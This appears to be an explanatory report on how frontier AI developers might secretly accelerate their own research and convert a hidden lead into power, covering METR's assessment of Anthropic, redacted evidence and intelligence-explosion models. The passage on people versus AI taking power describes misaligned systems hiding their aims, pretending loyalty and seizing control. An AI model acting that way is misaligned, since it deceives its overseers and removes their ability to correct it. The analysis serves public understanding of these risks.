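# Secret AI research acceleration at one developer and the concentration of power

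## What is the worry about a developer secretly speeding up its own research?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of its time. There are few of them. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research group Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on one demanding test of scientific knowledge as of April 2025. These companies sell access to their models, but they also use them to write code, run experiments and help build the next generation. The worry is that one company could do this so well and so quietly that it pulled far ahead of its rivals before anyone outside noticed, and that the few people in charge could then use the lead to take power that nobody had given them.

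Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, limit the term to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does sensitive in-house work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can buy it too. The broader definition fits the worry better, because a company can run the same model quite differently internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often give their staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that in-house systems may have permission to change the company's code or launch training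 runs.

Every model spends time in-house before release because testing, safety training and product work take months. Stix and colleagues collected the few recorded cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Some of the delay is caution. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies now think certain unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

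But a head start is also worth money. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive labour, and Stix and colleagues expect that a model able to do this work will at some point earn a company more if kept in-house than if sold. One hint of this is a September 2026 post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). He called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" during the weeks when outsiders could not use it, and said that his team had moved some plans forward by six months. He was talking about products and had one to promote, so the remark is weak evidence about the speed of research. It does show that people inside see early access as an edge over competitors.

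### Speed, gaps and leads

Research acceleration is how many times faster AI progress at a developer runs than some stated pace, usually the pace of an earlier year or of a team working without AI. In a hypothetical case, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that after a year a developer needs only a third of the computing power to train a model to the same performance. If an AI system raised the yearly gain to ninefold, efficiency would grow by a factor of 9^*t* over *t* years. Setting 9^*t* = 3 gives *t* = 0.5, so the developer would make a year's progress at the original pace in six months.

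They call a rise from a threefold to a ninefold yearly gain tripling the rate of progress, because nine is three times three. But this is a research acceleration of 2, since each year now brings the progress that used to take two. Threefold speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year. So a claim that AI makes research "three times faster" means little unless the speaker says what tripled and compared with when.

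The internal-external gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best in-house model and the best model outsiders can use. People often measure it in months. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a capability's first appearance and its announcement. But the same delay means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster, as the podcaster and essayist Patel (2026) notes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*.

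Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, could make progress much faster. Writers use the term loosely. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reserved the full version for AI that can repeatedly help build stronger successors with minimal human guidance. It said the industry had not reached that point, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing. Four months later, Patel applied the term to what the leading companies were already doing. Both usages describe AI repeatedly improving AI, but they differ in how many people are still involved.

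An invented example shows how these quantities fit together. Two companies, Alder and Birch, are level on 1 January, and each improves its algorithms threefold a year. Alder then finishes a model that doubles its research pace, and keeps it in-house. Birch sells everything it has as soon as it is ready. On 1 July Birch stands at about 1.7 times its January level and Alder at 3 times, so Alder is ahead by six months of work at the old pace. Yet the best Alder model on sale is one from January. Anyone who compared the two companies' public products would rank Birch first. Birch sees no reason to hurry, regulators see no reason to ask questions, and if nothing changes the hidden lead reaches a full year by the following January. (The sum leaves out chips and money, which a clever model cannot simply double.)

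A six-month lead is a commercial advantage, but a lead is decisive only if rivals and governments could no longer check the company or person holding it. How many months ahead a developer would need to be depends on what the extra capability can do, and nobody has a good way to measure this in advance.

A power grab means gaining power by breaking or evading the accepted rules for acquiring and limiting it. An executive who uses AI to break into an army's control systems and install himself as ruler has grabbed power, while a company that outsells all its competitors has not. Stix and colleagues describe a case in between, which they call unintentional, where a government comes to depend on one company's AI for its most important operations and political power gradually shifts to whoever controls the system. Perhaps no single step breaks a rule, which makes this case harder to classify and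 probably harder to stop.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. **AI speeds up research.** A developer's models take over enough of its researchers' work that progress runs well above the earlier pace, and each better model speeds up work on the next one.
2. **The speed-up stays hidden.** The gains come mainly from better software, so outsiders see no burst of data-centre building or chip buying that would give the company away.
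3. **A lead grows.** Competitors have to work with weaker models, and fall further behind with every month that the best one stays in-house.
4. **People convert the lead into power.** They might do it through wealth, through influence over governments, or by force, using AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.
5. **Nobody can stop it in time.** Courts, legislatures, regulators and rivals learn what has happened too late, or no longer have the means to respond.

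Each step can fail on its own. AI might write code very fast while experiments still wait for chips. An employee might talk to a journalist. A rival might make the same discoveries a few weeks later. Brilliant software might be of little use to someone without factories or soldiers. Even at the last step, a government might cut the power to the data centre. The following sections examine each step in turn.

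These steps are not independent, however. A large speed-up increases the lead a developer can gain in a given period of secrecy. It also means that fewer people know what is happening, because a company that has automated its research needs fewer researchers. A reader who doubts that AI can speed up research very much should therefore doubt most of the later steps too, while one who expects a huge speed-up has reason to think those steps are more likely than they seem when considered separately.

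A developer's lead could be dangerous even if it were public. In one of Forethought's illustrative scenarios, a popular president openly fills the government with AI systems that put his directives first, despite press protests and resignations. Secrecy adds to the danger by leaving anyone who might object less time to do so.

### Where the argument comes from

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, raised an early version of this worry in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticized the practice of testing a model shortly before release, because such tests don't stop an employee from misusing the model before then. METR also doubted that society wants a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful AI. It asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before their staff began using a model widely. Three months later, three texts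 argued more fully that a hidden lead could end in a seizure of power.

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought published a paper on AI-enabled coups on 15 April 2025. A developer's hidden lead is only one of the factors it covers. They name three things that would make a coup easier: AI workers that obey a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access for a few people to the most powerful capabilities. A head of state or a general could lead such a coup, as could a company executive. The danger exists even if no company is far ahead of the rest, but such a lead would make it considerably worse.

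Apollo Research published its own report on 17 April. While Forethought starts with coups and works back to the company, Stix and colleagues start with the company's private use of its models and ask what could go wrong if nobody governs it. Their second main scenario is "undetected and unconstrained power accumulation". The power is largely economic at first, because a firm of AI workers could outcompete human businesses in almost any field, and becomes political later. None of this requires ill will at the start. In their hypothetical case, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a new system, and the abuse may begin as "benign mission creep".

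Kokotajlo's essay, from the same month, is the shortest of the three and the most explicit about secrecy. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He predicts that the leaders of whichever project builds AGI will try to keep it secret while they use it to create stronger systems. He also expects them to tell the White House, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who was already in on the secret would treat the whistleblower as a traitor. In his scenario, the country's leaders may therefore know about the project while the public and most of the government do not.

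The three texts, all published within one month, were not independent discoveries. Stix and colleagues take their list of ways to carry out an AI-enabled coup from the Forethought paper, and they cite forecasts by Kokotajlo and his co-authors. Davidson thanked Kokotajlo and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the Apollo report, for comments on an earlier essay. Because of these ties, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. All three texts also rest on reasoning about future systems, with little direct evidence of what happens inside companies.

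When Forethought wrote, one premise of its argument was that no rule required a developer to disclose the capabilities of its in-house models. That has since changed. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, although Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for independently checking what the companies report.

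Others have since raised the concern too. Charnock and colleagues list concentration of power among the recognised risks of internal deployment, and Patel gives it as one reason to bar developers from building on a model that the public cannot use. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that Amodei voiced unease in February 2026 about the "overnight" concentration of power in the AI industry. His complaint is broader, and someone could share it without believing that a developer is secretly speeding up its research.

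### People taking power, and AI taking power

People often raise this worry alongside a different one about misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended. If such a system were capable enough and hid its aims, it might gather resources and take control itself. No human would then be in charge, whereas in the power grab described above, people hold the power and use AI as their tool.

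An AI takeover and a human takeover call for different remedies. If researchers learned to make AI do exactly what its developers want, that would remove most of the danger of an AI takeover. It would not reduce the danger of a human takeover, and might make one easier, because an owner trying to seize power could rely on the AI to obey. Forethought holds that the risk of a coup exists whether or not alignment succeeds. If alignment fails without anyone noticing, plotters might seize power with the help of AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal, and then lose it to those systems.

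Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover is debatable. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson tentatively leans towards thinking it would be. He reasons that developers train AI systems to behave decently, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, and that the sort of person who would seize a country is probably worse than average. He also gives the case against his view. If an AI seizes power, its training has already gone wrong somewhere, and future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done, with much less training in kindness. His comparison relies heavily on how pleasant the chatbots of the time were, which seems a thin basis for predicting how far more capable systems would behave.

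Kokotajlo argues that secrecy increases both the risk of concentrated power and the risk of misaligned AI. If only a few dozen people know what the newest system can do, only they can look for signs that it is deceiving them, and a similarly small group of company leaders and a few executive branch officials decides which warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that its makers believe is safe. He estimates that opening the models and the safety arguments to outsiders would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

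If the system does turn out to be trustworthy, the same few people have extraordinary power, with no one watching them. In Kokotajlo's example of how this could go wrong, the leaders are not malicious, but they fear that if they give up control they may stand trial for reckless decisions they made along the way. So they ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

Secrecy has some advantages. METR grants that keeping a model's existence quiet gives some protection against theft. Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would set off a race, and that whoever cut the most corners on safety would win it. He changed his mind because he came to think the race was happening anyway and that China's government would find out what American companies were doing whether or not the American public did. Much of his case for openness depends on that second judgement. If foreign governments knew little about this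 work, announcing each new capability could spur them on, and the choice between secrecy and openness would be much closer than he suggests.

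## How much is AI already speeding up AI research, and what can outsiders see?

Until autumn 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research beyond what the companies chose to publish. Then Anthropic let METR study its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far that the speed-up is real, but Anthropic removed much of the information others would need to check it.

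According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took up the working time of roughly two and a half METR employees. The assessors interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, headcount, staff use of AI and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. It saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR therefore relied on the company's own results for those models.

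Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Press coverage tended to leave out that limit. For example, an Associated Press story, which Scripps News published as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

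### How the index behind the estimate works

The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from one series of scores. The research group Epoch AI devised the Epoch Capabilities Index to condense a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards also use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form the method gives a model with capability *C*, facing a benchmark of difficulty *D*, an expected score of

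1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The analyst feeds in a large table of results, and the method finds the capabilities and difficulties that fit it best.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and a newer model scores 50% on the hard one but hasn't taken the easy one. If both benchmarks separate models equally sharply, the fit implies that the newer model would score about 97% on the easy one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, explains that the table of scores can therefore have many gaps.

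Anthropic built its own version, AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks that are mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so nobody can compare AECI scores directly with Epoch's, according to the companion page *Epoch AI*.

METR plotted Anthropic's scores against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the past year as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace.

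The interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa points out, it reflects only uncertainty about each model's score and not the analyst's choices. Capability has no natural unit, so the analyst has to assume how task difficulties are distributed, and an assumption that stretches the upper end of the scale makes recent gains look bigger. When METR tried other assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

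The estimate also fell, to 1.4, when METR included models from every developer. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also relatively slow, so a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. Its best models now score close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes the differences between those models increasingly hard to measure.

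In an earlier analysis of acceleration across the industry, Epoch AI warned that tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have sped up as much. The same caveat applies to METR's figure. Deciding which experiments are worth running is a large part of research, and no benchmark grades it well.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A developer's progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster in 2024, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Another new technique of this kind could explain a faster pace at Anthropic.

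After considering other explanations, METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the total speedup is a factor of 2, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point. METR thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

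So far, AI seems to contribute mostly by helping people get through more work. One researcher said that colleagues now try experiments they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, though staff reported "signs of life". The worry about recursive self-improvement depends on how soon AI can make such contributions.

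### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could disclose the cuts and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that they did, and that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods are getting, apart from extra computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Separately, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion.

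As a result, readers can follow the argument from the index, which on its own allows anything from 1.1 to 2.9, but they cannot see why METR settled near 2. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with four-fifths of the change, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not read the unredacted version.) METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be its most important finding for anyone worried about a runaway lead, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

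Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, made the same concession on 4 December when she wrote to a British parliamentary committee that had asked about the redactions. She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR, and called the redactions a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

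The explanation is plausible, since a rival would greatly value knowing how a competitor doubled its pace. But it applies to the evidence the public needs to judge how fast Anthropic is moving, and it will become a stronger reason to withhold that evidence as the methods improve. Publishing everything might not have settled how fast Anthropic is moving. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

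### What the public models show

A careful outsider might have found the acceleration without any of this, though the case would have been weaker. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see an unchanged pace except for one sudden jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described publicly in April 2026.

A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration look the same at first, because both put a new model above the old trend line. After a one-off jump, later models improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, while after a lasting acceleration they pull further and further away from the old line. Telling the two apart requires data on the newest models, and in autumn 2026 some of those existed only inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic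 had published with its Haiku model to about 1.9. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. More importantly, adding the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible than a one-off jump.

Outsiders lack both the newest models and many of the tests that would show what is new about them. Anthropic put Mythos about 5.8 points above its earlier AECI trend, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the jump equaled about five months of progress at the old rate. Outsiders cannot rerun that calculation because most of the benchmarks behind it are internal to the company.

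This is the most direct evidence so far of an internal-external gap at Anthropic, but it does not show how many months the gap is. Working that out would require knowing when each model came into use. METR obtained the dates on which models became available to most employees, including models the company never released, but people without that access have to guess. When Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried in July to match changes in Anthropic's output to its models, he could write only that the company "probably had access" to two of them in the last quarter of 2025.

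### Staff surveys and code counts

Companies more often publish two other figures, how much faster their staff feel they work and how much code they write. Both are easy to collect, and both show far larger gains than the pace of model improvement does.

In October, Anthropic staff voted by emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the company's best in-house model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR considered the polls very loose evidence. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a trial with open-source programmers in early 2025, METR found that they thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Some of that error came from inexperience with the tools, but Anthropic's staff are experienced with them.

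An earlier survey at Anthropic, in March 2026, had produced a median answer of 4. It is hard to know what respondents meant by this. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a strict interpretation: Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

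Even from an accurate answer, you could not infer how fast the models are improving, because researchers are only one input. Cotra works backwards from METR's factor of 2 to estimate the speed-up in staff labour it implies. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods. If growth in training compute has not sped up, better methods must supply the whole increase. She estimates that they would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if bigger runs used to supply between a third and a half of progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. She then raises the estimate to about 10 because new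 ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

This is surprisingly close to the polls' 12, but I would not put much weight on the match. The polls were casual, Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and modest changes to her assumptions shift it a lot.

Code volume has the opposite fault of being precise about the wrong thing. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa worked out what this could mean for research. He started from a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then eight times the code gives

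8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times the research output per person. One might object that extra code is useless without extra thinking to go with it. Kwa tested this with a more general formula and the answer hardly moved, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. The reason is that if extra code were nearly useless, researchers would have moved their time elsewhere, and code output could have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster. That would have freed so many hours for thinking that research sped up anyway.

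The estimate is less reliable when it comes to the code itself, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa takes a rough figure from METR's trial and supposes that AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long, which reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4. If he also allows for AI helping most on routine code, researcher output is only 1.8 to 2.1 times what it was. People also build things they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long-running agents, and redoing a project's entire statistics for a single sanity check. Some people also write more code because it is now fun. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

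Even a 2.8-fold gain in labour would not double the overall pace of research. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power the rest, which puts the speedup at about 1.77 times. Cotra's steps give only 1.3 to 1.5 times for the same gain. The two calculations need not contradict each other, because Kwa's data are from the spring and he assumes AI helps only with code. But the difference shows how little an outsider can conclude from a count of lines of code.

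The usual remedy is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. Such trials are becoming difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks from its trial because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial was therefore missing the tasks where AI helped most, and METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was probably too low.

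### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has released more of this kind of data than Anthropic has, and it chose and compiled the measures itself. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built what it calls an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period.

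OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) two months later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to the process, even though its heaviest users use $23,000 worth of AI in a day.

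Rates that double in seven months cannot be converted directly into an estimate of how much research has sped up. They cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and people may simply have learned which ones an agent can manage. In the September data, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was unclear. The work that agents don't do also limits the speedup. If agents did half of all research work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so research would go at most twice as fast. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents did in August.

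### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's statements about its own speed changed quickly over 2026, and METR was twice able to compare them with private data. METR first reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but largely because of its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model was automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal well before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* adds that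 Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In April, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace. In August, it wrote in a public report that AI was speeding it up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, which Brinsa describes, and which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

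The public sentence was strictly true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But no method in this field can tell 1.97 from 2, and readers would naturally have pictured a figure well below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

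The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses it as a trigger. As Cotra summarises the July version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

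On 10 November, in an amended filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, and declaring a threshold early is more cautious than waiting. But it means the announcement rests partly on forecasts, and forecasts were among the things Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. If METR is right that the July models may already have qualified, the public heard almost four months late. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made nearly eight months of progress in that time.

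## How large a lead could one developer build unnoticed?

A developer's lead depends on how much faster than its rivals it moves, and for how long. If it runs at *m* times the ordinary pace of progress and its rivals run at *n* times, then after *T* months it has gained

(*m* − *n*) × *T*

months of ordinary progress on them. Six months of secrecy would bring the following leads:

| Developer's pace | Rivals at a standstill (*n* = 0) | Rivals at the ordinary pace (*n* = 1) | Rivals at three-quarters of the developer's pace |
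|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| *m* = 5 | 30 months | 24 months | 7.5 months |

The 12 and 30 months are upper limits because they assume that rivals stop entirely, which little short of a ban would cause. The rest of the table shows why you cannot infer a company's lead from its speed alone. METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast compares the company with its own past. If its rivals have also doubled their pace, Anthropic's lead has not grown.

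A rival running at five times the ordinary pace would close a lead of 24 months of ordinary progress in under five months if the leader stopped. But as Patel noted, a fixed delay means a larger gap in progress when progress is faster. A rival that always stays four calendar months behind lacks four months of ordinary progress at the ordinary pace, and twenty if both companies speed up fivefold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this widening gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

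### When AI does all the research

The formula treats *m* as a constant, but if AI improves AI, the pace changes. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider AI that can do every task in software research, which covers the algorithms, training data and tools around a model, but not the chips. They hold computing power fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

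A toy example shows how AI-driven research could either speed up or fizzle out. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is fizzling out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, progress would in theory become infinite after eight months. An intelligence explosion is a milder version of this, in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less.

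Eth and Davidson sum up the contest between the two forces in one number, *r*: the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work ever done in the field, doubles once. One software doubling therefore needs 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/*r*). Each successive software doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are there to do it. So each doubling takes

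2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. With *r* = 1.2 that factor is 0.89, and with *r* = 0.8 it is 1.19. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take a little over six months in the first case and almost 25 in the second.

Progress that is slowing down can still be fast. With *r* = 0.8 and a first doubling that again takes one month, software would double nearly seven times in the first year, compared with about four times a year recently. Eth and Davidson give a more extreme case, with *r* = 0.9 and a first doubling that takes three days. The first year would bring about five years of progress at today's rate, the second a year and a half, and the third about one. A company that kept that first year's progress to itself would have a very large lead, even though its progress was slowing.

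Whether *r* is above 1 also determines whether a head start grows by itself. Suppose two developers automate their research from the same level of software, one four months after the other. With *r* = 1.2, the leader is five doublings ahead when the rival starts and almost thirteen ahead four months later. With *r* = 0.8, the lead shrinks over those four months from about three doublings to two.

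Thirteen is too high, however, because by then the leader would be doubling its software every four days. Ord calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the generation time, and shows that progress cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Large training runs can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows by how much.

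Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made the model more realistic by letting *r* fall as software nears its physical limits and by adding an exponent *p* to account for the waste that comes from many researchers working at once. Each doubling then takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. The assumptions behind their median case imply a *p* of about 0.3. If *r* stays constant, ten doublings then take 8.6 months with *r* = 1.2 and 12.8 months with *r* = 0.8. This gap is much smaller than before, so the size of the first jump in speed matters more.

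For that jump, Davidson and Houlden supposed that 30 AI copies replace each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. A simple economic model suggested that software progress would go 15 times faster. Surveys of researchers gave estimates of 10 to 28 times, though one survey had only five respondents. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They estimated about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of total AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. In the lead formula, three years of progress in one year means *m* = 3, so a rival that stayed at the ordinary pace would end that year two years behind.

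These odds apply only once AI does all the research, which no company has achieved. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the specific numbers.

### What is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by counting how many times software efficiency doubled each time total research doubled. The best data concern computer vision, where Epoch AI's estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson collected Epoch's figures for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Their best guess for AI as a whole was 1 to 4.

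Davidson and Houlden reached their median of 1.2 by starting from the same 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because the computing power available for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy discoveries that each larger generation of hardware brings, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Each step is reasonable, but several are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so modest changes in judgment would move the estimate below it.

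In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill used counts of research papers to estimate *r* in three areas of AI. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% range lies entirely above 1 only for language models. They distrust the method because paper counts miss ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which came largely from computer vision.

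They also estimated *r* a different way, from the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022, and got roughly 0.96. That still assumes computing power keeps growing along with research labour. If computing power stopped growing, they calculate that all their estimates would fall to about a third of their value, which would put every one below 1.

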